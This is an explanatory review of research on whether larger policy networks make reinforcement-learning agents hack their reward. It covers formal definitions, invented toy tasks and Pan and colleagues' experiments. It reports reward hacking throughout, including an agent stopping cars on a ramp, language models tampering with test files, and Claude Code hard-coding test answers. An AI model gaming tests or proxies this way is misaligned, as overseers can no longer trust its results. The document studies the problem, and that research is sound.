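# Does a richer function approximator make reinforcement-learning agents hack their reward more?

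## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward something a computer can measure. Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects this reward without advancing the designers' aim, or while damaging it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether agents with larger neural networks do this more.

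The standard example of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to score points by turning in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

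The true reward measures what the designers want, which here is finishing the race well. They use it to judge the agent but not to train it. The agent trains on the proxy reward, which here is the score. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. An exploit is a particular behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as circling in the lagoon. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the fault lies in the specified task and not in the learning algorithm, which worked as intended when it found a high score. Specification gaming is the other common name for reward hacking.

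### Tables, linear rules and networks

The function approximator is the adjustable formula that represents the policy. An invented task shows how much the choice of formula matters. A cleaning robot works in a corridor of eleven squares, with a charger on the middle square and dirt at both ends. It observes its square and its battery level, from 1 to 10, and can move left or right. A good policy heads for the charger when the battery is low and for the nearer end when the battery is high.

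A lookup table stores one action for each of the 110 combinations of square and battery level, so it can represent any fixed policy for this task. A linear rule multiplies the position by one weight and the battery level by another, adds a constant, and moves right if the total is positive. No setting of its three adjustable numbers gives the good policy. On a low battery, the robot must go right from the left half of the corridor and left from the right half. On a high battery it must do the reverse, and no single straight line separates the "go right" cases from the "go left" ones. A neural network passes the two observations through a layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. It then combines the units' outputs. Four units, with 17 adjustable numbers in the whole network, are enough for the good policy.

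An approximator's policy class is the set of all policies it can represent, and its capacity is how large and varied that class is. Researchers usually report how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, an approximator has as a rough stand-in for capacity. The table in this example has the most parameters and the richest class, but it learns each entry separately, so experience on one square doesn't change its entries for the next. Tables, linear rules and networks also have no fixed ranking by capacity. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, a table is a special case of a linear rule, with a separate input for every state. With one well-chosen extra input, the robot's linear rule can also represent the good policy. Tables are impractical for chess or raw video because they would be impossibly large. Most experiments rest on the working assumption, stated by Santana (2025) in *An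 Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, that more parameters generally let a policy represent more complex mappings from situations to actions.

### What "a bigger model" can mean

Many algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of a situation, meaning how much reward will follow from it, and these estimates guide the actor's updates. A larger critic may improve the training signal, but it doesn't increase the range of policies the actor can represent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied network size in four simulated environments, but they always gave the actor and the critic the same size, so their results can't show how much of an effect came from each. The actor and the critic can also learn different goals from the same training, as Langosco, Koch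 and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

When the proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences, someone may enlarge the reward model instead of the policy. This changes what the policy is trained to maximize but not the policy class, and a better reward model may well leave fewer errors to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied policy size against a fixed judge and concluded that researchers must examine policy capacity, reward model capacity and length of training together.

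Pan and colleagues also varied how finely an agent could act, how well it could observe and how long it trained. They group these with network size as "optimisation power", by which they mean the effective search space of policies. This grouping suits a concern about stronger agents in general. It is less useful for a question about representation, because longer training searches the same policy class more thoroughly without adding policies to it.

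Language models also start reinforcement learning with prior knowledge. If a model was trained on millions of programs, that knowledge includes what a test file is and how to tamper with one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) first trained several models on the same worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which showed cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed close to zero. The two models are nearly the same size, so parameter count does not explain the difference.

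Whether a richer function approximator makes agents hack their reward more is a question about policy capacity. A clean test would enlarge the policy network and keep everything else fixed. Replacing a small language model with a large one also changes prior knowledge and often the speed of learning.

### Measuring hacking

The most direct method, which Pan and colleagues used, is to train agents of increasing size on the proxy, then plot proxy reward and true reward against the number of parameters. If hacking worsens with size, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls as the number of parameters grows.

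Another method is to count exploits. Khalifa and colleagues set an arithmetic puzzle inside a small coding task, where the model could either solve the puzzle or alter the files that define and check it. They counted a hack whenever the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0, and could compute both exactly, which is possible in few tasks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model to judge whether each output was hacking. The judge also compared each output with one from the model being trained, taken before reinforcement learning.

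Coding benchmarks often measure hacking by the gap between two scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of single features (for a database, one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows) and held out tests that combine those features. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

These measures can rank the same agents differently. In this example with made-up numbers, a small and a large agent each attempt 100 coding tasks, and real solutions pass the held-out tests while exploits fail them.

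| | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes visible tests | 40 | 90 |
| of these, by solving the task | 20 | 60 |
| of these, by an exploit | 20 | 30 |
| Exploits per task attempted | 20% | 30% |
| Exploits per visible pass | 50% | 33% |
| Visible minus held-out pass rate | 20 points | 30 points |

The large agent hacks more per task but less per pass. Its true reward is three times as high, so a plot of both rewards against agent size would show no damage.

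Khalifa and colleagues defend counting per pass by arguing that an agent that fails every visible test would otherwise score zero and look honest. But a count restricted to passes misses failed attempts to cheat. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) saw the coding agent Claude Code hard-code the answers to some tests and still fail others that it could see.

Real results show similar conflicts. Yao and colleagues trained models with a reward that scored only the form of an answer and favoured refusals. The hacking rate they measured fell from 42.6 percent in a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent in one with 32 billion. But the judge still rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's outputs as worse than its outputs before reinforcement learning, so the hacking rate alone overstates how much scale helped.

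Ordinary bugs can also produce a gap between visible and held-out scores. Gabor and colleagues found honest solutions that failed a held-out test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly, and shortcut solutions that passed every test. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as hacking because the held-out tests demand nothing beyond the written specification. The failures they count include a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly an exploit, but also features that work singly and break when combined, which is a mistake any weak programmer makes. So their finding that weaker models show larger gaps may partly reflect differences in skill.

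### Failures that look similar

An incompetent agent scores low on both the proxy reward and the true reward. A boat that drives into a wall and stays there, for example, is not reward hacking, because an agent can hardly exploit a proxy on which it scores badly.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, and the agent scored badly on it once conditions changed, whereas a reward-hacking agent scores well on the reward it trained on. The remedies also differ. Placing the coin at random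 in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, but more varied races would not have made the CoastRunners score a better measure of racing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the names for reward hacking or its close relatives, which is too loose for a question about errors in the proxy.

### A definition by correlation

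A claim that the true reward fell needs a baseline for comparison. For the fall to count as hacking, the proxy must also have been a reasonable stand-in for the true reward. An agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward would lower it, but nobody would call that hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses both problems with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind when they chose the reward.

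Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average discounted reward that a policy π earns under R. Then R̃ counts as a proxy if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation with R is some r greater than 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Their traffic example has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy is a standard model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed meets the definition of a proxy. An agent optimised for average speed stops its cars on the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely but the cars on the ramp never arrive. True reward falls from about −2,280 under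 the base policy to about −57,380. The correlation breaks down because human drivers almost never stop for good on a ramp. The definition lets proxy and true reward differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, by Skalse and colleagues, admits only rescaled versions of the true reward.

The definition applies to whole policies, not single outputs. The large agent solves 60 of the 100 invented coding tasks, and a third of its passes are exploits. It is still not reward hacking if the base policy solves 20 tasks, but it would be if the base policy solved 70. The definition does not include capacity. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable when a policy that is optimal for it among all possible policies performs worse than the base policy. A network too small to represent any such policy might train on a hackable proxy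 without doing harm.

### Two expectations

That possibility is why many researchers expect capacity to make hacking worse. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The lagoon loop, for example, took a steady turn and careful timing, and a cruder policy that couldn't time the targets might have scored best by following the course. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that any evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, some of them bad, and that a stronger policy under optimisation pressure will find the bad ones that take little effort.

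More capacity might instead reduce hacking by making the intended behaviour achievable. In a boat race, a policy that cannot handle bends and other boats may circle because it can do no better. More capacity would not have solved the problem in CoastRunners, where the loop scored more than any normal finish could, so the argument requires a proxy that rewards good work at least as much as the exploit. Many tests of code meet this condition, since a correct program passes them all. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote their training examples, sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. In the *EvilGenie* tests, Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they solved more of the problems, though Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

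## Why a larger set of policies can lower or raise true reward

The expectation that capacity makes hacking worse rests on three premises:

1. A richer policy class contains the poorer one, so its best proxy score is at least as high.
2. Some of the added policies beat every old policy on the proxy but earn less true reward.
3. Training finds those policies.

If a richer policy class contains every policy in a poorer one, its best proxy score can't, by definition, be lower, because the poorer class's best policy is still available. A wider network contains a narrower one in this sense, since setting the outgoing weights of the extra units to zero gives back the narrower network. Two language models of different designs need not be related this way, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

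The richer class contains every policy in the smaller one, so its best policy under the true reward is also at least as good. Any harm must therefore come from selecting policies by the proxy, and that selection can either lower or raise the true reward.

### A task where the richer class does harm

In an invented task, the agent starts each round in one of two equally likely states, regardless of its earlier actions. The agent can either work or exploit.

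| | State one | State two |
|---|---|---|
| Work | proxy 1, true 1 | proxy 1, true 1 |
| Exploit | proxy 3, true −1 | proxy −3, true −3 |

Suppose policies in the poorer class can't distinguish the two states, so each must act the same way in both. Always working earns an average of 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always exploiting earns (3 − 3)/2 = 0 on the proxy and −2 on the true reward. Training on the proxy therefore favours always working, which earns a true reward of 1.

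A policy that can tell the states apart does better on the proxy by exploiting in state one and working in state two. It earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on the proxy and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 on the true reward. Moving to the richer class raises the best proxy score from 1 to 2 and lowers true reward from 1 to 0. The poorer class avoids the exploit only because it can't exploit in state one, where that raises the proxy score, without also exploiting in state two, where that lowers it.

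This protection disappears if the proxy's error is large enough. Suppose the exploit's proxy reward in state one is x instead of 3. The richer class exploits there whenever x is above 1, but the poorer class exploits only when (x − 3)/2 is above 1, or x is above 5. Between 1 and 5, the richer class has the lower true reward, as before. Above 5, the comparison reverses because both classes exploit in state one, but the poorer class must also exploit in state two. Its true reward is then −2, compared with 0 for the richer class.

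### A task where the richer class helps

Now suppose action A is correct in state one and action B is correct in state two. The correct action gives 3 on both the proxy and the true reward, and the wrong one gives −3 on both. In either state, an exploit gives 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

If a policy must take the same action in both states, always choosing A or always choosing B is right half the time and earns an average of 0. The exploit earns 2 on the proxy, so training favours it, and true reward is 0. A policy that can tell the states apart earns 3 on the proxy by choosing correctly, so training favours that over the exploit and true reward rises from 0 to 3. If the exploit earned 4 on the proxy, both classes of policy would use it and the extra capacity would change nothing, as with the lagoon loop in CoastRunners.

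In both tasks, the richer class raises the best proxy score by exactly 1 point, so the improvement looks the same to someone who sees only the proxy. The tasks differ in the gap between the winning policy's proxy reward and its true reward (proxy minus true). This gap grows from 0 to 2 in the work-or-exploit task and shrinks from 2 to 0 in the matching task. True reward falls whenever the gap grows by more than the proxy score does.

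### How the premise about added policies depends on the proxy

Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the law in a very simple model, where the measure equals the true goal plus a random error. Only a very weak form of the law holds when the errors are normally distributed, but when large errors are more common (a "heavy tail"), the law can become strong, and optimising the measure can do harm.

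A policy can score very high because it does well on the goal or because the measure has a large error in its favour. If the goal and the error are independent, normal and equally variable, a policy that scores 10 points above average on the measure is on average 5 points above average on the goal, so selecting for higher scores keeps helping, at half the apparent rate. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors and are very weak evidence about the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that for some proxies the true utility ends up no better than with no optimisation, while for others it grows without limit despite the errors.

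These results are about how hard someone optimises, not how many policies are available. They also apply to capacity if a larger policy class behaves like a larger sample from which training picks the top scorer. This is only roughly true, because the policies a wider network adds are closely related to the old ones.

A recent theorem links hacking to the number of parameters, but it assumes most of what it would need to show. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language. The reward depends on whether a solver can handle the translation, so the model can cheat by writing an easier problem. They define a "hacking gradient", which points in the direction in parameter space where reward rises most beyond what better translation explains. For a small step of fixed length,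 the largest possible hacking gain equals the length of this gradient.

Zhang and colleagues then assume that the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. If each of its P components has typical size σ, its length is about σ√P, so a hundred times as many parameters allow ten times the gain. This assumes, in effect, that each added parameter creates as much room for hacking as the earlier ones did. Under the same assumption about the gradient of correct translation, the possible gain in correctness would also grow with √P, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hacking to outgrow useful skill.

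### What follows if training finds the best proxy score

Whether training finds the added policies is an empirical question. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the case where it does, using an agent that knows its environment and, by definition, carries out the policy with the highest proxy reward. The proxy is fixed and scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They prove that under certain conditions this agent does catastrophically badly unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

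Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot just falls over and lies there. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, so true reward is highest at an intermediate level of capability. The two invented tasks suggest how capacity might produce a similar curve, if an agent first becomes able to do the job and later becomes able to identify the cases where cheating increases its proxy reward. But capability in their proof means knowing the environment and maximising the proxy successfully, so a large network that trains badly doesn't count as capable.

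### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid assumptions about training by asking whether any improvement on the proxy could be a loss on the true reward. A proxy R̃ and a true reward R are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, R̃) < J(π′, R̃) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R)

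Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no two such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Enlarging a set can make an unhackable pair hackable but never the reverse, because the two policies that make a pair hackable remain in the larger set. In the work-or-exploit task, the pair is unhackable for policies that must act the same across states and hackable for policies that can tell the states apart.

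Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). A proxy that gives equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

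That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns, on average, 0.5 on the two-room proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks these two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so it is hackable.

Their main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the uninteresting cases where one reward gives every policy the same value or both rewards rank all policies identically. The same holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

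The proof relies on visit counts. The visit count of a state and an action is the number of times a policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by the matching visit count:

J(π, R) = Σ R(s, a) × F^π(s, a)

Here F^π(s, a) is the visit count. The sum is linear in the visit counts, so one can picture each policy as a point and each reward as a direction. A policy's value is how far its point lies along that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some steps from any point raise the value under one and lower it under the other. A set of policies with some volume, meaning room to adjust every action probability a little, always contains such a step, so it includes two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

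When the set of policies is finite, a change that would raise the proxy and lower the true reward may not lead to another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually turns the direction of the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, and the reward that produces the tie can serve as the proxy because a tie does not reverse their order.

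*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the theorem by showing that it fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, as they always do for a set of two. If the only policies are "always work" and "always exploit", a second reward can rank them the same way as the first, rank them the opposite way or make them tie, and none of these gives an unhackable pair of the interesting kind.

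### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't show how often hacking happens, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Two rewards are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the loss is tiny and training would never produce a policy close to either one.

In the matching task, greater capacity makes the proxy and true reward hackable in the formal sense, but it also makes the trained agent stop exploiting. When policies must act alike in every state, the true reward is always 0, so the pair is unhackable even though the agent spends all its time on the exploit. For stochastic policies that can tell the states apart, the pair is hackable, because always exploiting earns 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while choosing correctly 60 percent of the time and wrongly 40 percent of the time earns 0.6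 on both. But training these policies to the best proxy score gives a true reward of 3.

The theorems also don't settle what happens with a small network. A stochastic policy for the cleaning robot in the corridor sets 110 probabilities, one for each combination of square and battery level. A table's policies fill a region with volume in this 110-dimensional space, but the network with 17 adjustable numbers can reach only a thin surface within it. That surface contains infinitely many policies but has no volume, so neither theorem covers it. Skalse and colleagues construct one infinite set of this kind that allows interesting unhackable pairs and another that does not.

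They conclude that designers who optimise rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. The theorems don't establish which limits work, and in the matching task the limit causes the problem, so this conclusion is not an argument for small networks.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Visit counts also help explain what happens during training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) start from the feasible set, which is all the visit counts that some policy can produce. In a finite environment, this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Training on the proxy roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a side, then continues along that side.

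The work-or-exploit task is small enough to draw. Let x be the probability of exploiting in state one and y the probability of exploiting in state two. The feasible set is then a square, with x and y each running from 0 to 1, and the average rewards are

proxy = 1 + x − 2y
true = 1 − x − 2y

An untrained agent that tosses a coin in each state starts in the centre. Steepest ascent on the proxy lowers y twice as fast as it raises x.

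| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Path meets the edge of the square | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Exploiting less in state two raises both the proxy and the true reward, while exploiting more in state one raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. At first the agent does both, and true reward rises because the gain from state two is larger than the loss from state one. Once y reaches 0, the agent can't exploit any less in state two, so it can raise the proxy further only by exploiting more in state one, which lowers true reward.

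Karwowski and colleagues express this with angles. If the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward must rise at first along a path that starts inside the polytope. It can start to fall at a side only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to that side. In the example these angles are about 53 and 27 degrees, so a fall is possible. The path may meet many sides, and each is another place where true reward might start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, which is why they expect a fall to become more likely as optimisation continues.

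To see how common this is, they sampled small environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The fall tended to be larger when the two rewards in a pair were further apart, but the number of states made no significant difference. They varied the strength of optimisation but did not vary the capacity of the policy, which could always set its action probabilities separately in every state.

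They also derive a rule for stopping early, given a limit on the angle between the rewards. In the example, the rule with the correct angle would stop at the edge, where true reward is 0.25. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

One commenter on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* argued that real proxies break down completely in some situations, as when people farm snakes to collect a bounty on dead ones, rather than being slightly inaccurate copies of the goal. A co-author replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so it may be large even between two rewards that agree on everything people normally do. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through visit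 counts. Both objections limit how well the angle can predict hacking in practice, but they don't affect the explanation of why a boundary can turn improvement into harm.

### Restricting the policy class

A less expressive policy can reach only part of the feasible set. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes that part for agents that can't distinguish certain states and so must treat them alike. The reward is still linear in the visit counts, but the restriction adds polynomial equations that the visit counts must satisfy, so the reachable set is usually curved. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses the same description to search for good policies. Neither paper discusses proxy rewards, so any consequence for Goodhart's law is an inference.

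In the work-or-exploit task, acting alike means x = y, which restricts the agent to a diagonal of the square. The proxy is 1 − x and the true reward is 1 − 3x. Training moves the agent from the centre to the corner where it always works, and true reward rises from −0.5 to 1 without falling. Except at that corner, the agent can no longer reach the edge along which the unrestricted agent lost true reward. The restriction also achieves a higher true reward than early stopping, which reached only 0.25.

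A different restriction has the opposite effect. Suppose a policy always works in state two but can choose freely in state one. The proxy is now 1 + x and the true reward is 1 − x, so true reward falls from the first step and ends at 0. Both restricted classes have one parameter, so the number of parameters doesn't determine whether a restriction prevents hacking. That depends on which behaviours the restriction ties together.

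In this task the reachable set is a straight line only because the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. When they do, the line can bend, and Müller and Montúfar show that a reward can then have several separate peaks. An agent that only accepts changes that increase its reward may stop at a lower peak, so a restricted class of policies may fall short of even its own best proxy score. Karwowski and colleagues' argument that the proxy gain never increases along the path also relies on a polytope containing the straight line between any two of its points. A curved set may not contain that line, so a small network could in principle improve slowly for a while and then find an exploit that raises its proxy reward quickly.

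## Network size varied in four simulated environments

By 2022 researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking, but nobody had systematically studied when it appears. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents with small and large networks on each. Agents with larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies.

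### Four environments, nine proxies

In the traffic environment, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers and observes only those cars and their nearest neighbours. In the COVID environment, the agent sees test results from a simulated population and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions. In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies for points. In the glucose environment, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.

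Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives some of them too much or too little weight. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push traffic jams onto side streets.

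| Environment | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell with size? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
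| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health, economy and political cost | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Health, economy and political cost | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Survival with smooth flying | Gives smooth flying too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
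| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival with few shots | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The traffic and COVID agents used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The glucose agents used SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. The Riverraid agents used IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The networks varied in both width and depth, and the largest in each environment had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

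Only one of the four misweighted proxies did more harm at larger sizes, compared with four of the five other proxies. A wrong weight might usually make the proxy differ less from the true reward than a wrong quantity does, which would explain this pattern. But the types overlap, since leaving out political cost is listed in the table as an ontological error but is also a misweighting with a weight of zero. If it were counted as a misweighting, the counts would be two of five misweighted proxies and three of four others, and the difference would mean little with so few cases.

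### Why the merging car stops

The best-known case is the highway ramp, where the reward is average speed, a proxy for short commutes. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, had no reason to brake.

A made-up example shows how this raises one average and makes the other much worse. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, all with 600 metres to go. If the ramp cars merge, they average 15 metres per second and the highway cars average 20. If the front ramp car stops, both ramp cars stand still and the highway cars average 25.

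| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Commute on the highway | 30 s | 24 s |
| Commute from the ramp | 40 s | As long as the cars wait |
| Average commute | 31 s | More than 31 s once they have waited 94 s |

A stopped car lowers the average speed, which is the proxy, only by a small fixed amount, because its speed can't go below zero. The faster highway traffic more than makes up for this. But the true reward depends on commute time, and the stopped car's commute grows without limit.

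The exploit also depends on the mix of traffic. In this example, stopping makes each highway car 5 metres per second faster and each ramp car 15 slower, so it raises the proxy only if there are more than three highway cars for every ramp car.

### Sudden drops

True reward at the merge dropped sharply at a certain network size, where the agents switched from merging to blocking. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a level of capability at which behaviour changes qualitatively and true reward falls steeply. They found one for three of the traffic proxies and for the COVID proxy without political cost. For the glucose proxy, true reward fell without a phase transition.

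Phase transitions matter for safety because tests on smaller agents may give no warning. Someone who trained only networks small enough that the agents still merged would have concluded that average speed was a good proxy. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed using a detector to flag policies that behave abnormally, and they tested several simple versions.

A jump is plausible at the merge because strategies between the two work poorly. A car that creeps down the ramp holds up the cars behind it and still makes the highway traffic brake when it joins. But a jump in a plot of reward against network size can also come from chance. Training uses random starting weights and random experience, so two runs with identical settings may end with different strategies. The summary of the nine proxies gives only a yes or no for each, without reporting how much repeated runs at the same size differed.

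That disagreement can be very large. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded agents for average speed at the same kind of merge, using one network size and five runs per setting. They added a penalty for straying from the situations and actions that occur in ordinary driving, and varied its weight. One form of the penalty gave the following results around the critical weight.

| Weight of the penalty | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
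|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54,350 | 2,810 |
| 0.00002 | −1,350 | 30,280 |
| 0.00004 | −1,150 | 60 |

The agents hacked with the lightest of these penalties, and all five drove well with the heaviest. With the middle penalty, at least three agents drove well, given the median, but one or two others must have failed about as badly as those with the lightest penalty, because the spread was 30,280.

This partly supports the idea of a phase transition, because repeated runs in this environment show that true reward changes abruptly when the pressure to maximise the proxy passes a certain level. Near that level, however, chance determines which strategy a run ends with, so a sweep with one run per network size could show the change at the wrong size or make a single unlucky run look like a threshold. A trend over many network sizes is better evidence than the position of any one drop.

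### Proxies that larger agents did not exploit more

In Riverraid, both the proxy reward and the true reward rose with agent size, even though the two seem to conflict. The "pacifist" proxy rewards the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Pan and colleagues used the ordinary game score as the true reward, and the game gives points for shooting things. Larger agents did shoot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer, and they scored points by passing checkpoints along the river.

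The agents used the extra capacity to steer better, which improves both the proxy and the true score because a plane that crashes early does badly on both. For these agents, that improvement outweighed the points they lost by holding fire. This is a real example of the pattern in the matching task, where a richer policy class raised true reward because it made the intended behaviour possible.

Some of the pacifist agents still hacked their reward, using a simulator bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running. A plane that doesn't move can't crash and has nothing to shoot at, so the agent earns a high proxy reward without making progress in the game. The trend with size was favourable despite these exploits, which an average over agents could easily hide.

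The other Riverraid proxy gives too little weight to smooth flying, while the true reward is for surviving and flying smoothly. Agents with larger networks did no worse than agents with smaller ones. But when Pan and colleagues followed training with this proxy, both rewards rose at first, and then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell.

The two findings are compatible because a sweep over sizes compares agents with one another, not with a fixed standard. If small and large agents all learn to fly jerkily by the end of training, true reward is low at every size and the trend is flat. A "no" in the table therefore means that extra capacity did not lower true reward, not that the proxy was safe. The "yes" verdicts are limited in a similar way, because a larger agent can earn less true reward than a smaller one and still do better than an ordinary policy, which is the baseline in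 the definition by correlation.

The remaining two negative cases are misweightings, one in traffic and one in COVID. How serious an error sounds is evidently a poor guide to whether larger agents will exploit it. In the COVID environment, leaving out the political cost led to a phase transition, while giving health too little weight did not, even though it sounds like the worse error in a pandemic.

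### Other kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues knew that a larger network does not always make an agent more capable, so as a check they varied three other things that should. One was training time, which gave the Riverraid result just described. How far longer training causes reward hacking on its own is a separate question.

The second check varied how finely the traffic agent could act by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. A larger step meant coarser control. With network size fixed, finer control lowered true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same. The third check gave the COVID agent better observations by randomly testing more of the simulated population. The proxy reward hardly changed, and true reward fell slightly.

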